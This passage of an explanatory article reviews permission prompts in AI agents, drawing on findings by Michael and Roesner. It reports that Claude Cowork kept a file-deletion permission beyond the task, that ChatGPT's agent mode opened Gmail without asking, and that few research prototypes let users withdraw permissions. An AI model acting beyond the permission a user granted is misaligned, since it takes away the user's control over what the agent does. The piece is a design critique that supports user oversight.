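The field for the exact action should also state how long the permission lasts. When Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task. But the old session kept the permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within the app.

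OpenAI's products handled permission very differently. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, the company's coding agent, offered automated review as an option that was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

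Research prototypes also leave some of these gaps. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The walkthroughs of commercial products mainly covered settings and enforcement, so they do not show how often the prompts state the worst possible result or a way to check it. The products may also have changed since June.

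An agent can cover most of the fields in a short prompt. Before sending an email, it might ask: "Send this to 40 people outside your company? You cannot recall it. Without an answer, it stays in Drafts. Check the recipient list." This 23-word prompt needs no countdown because nothing happens until the user replies.
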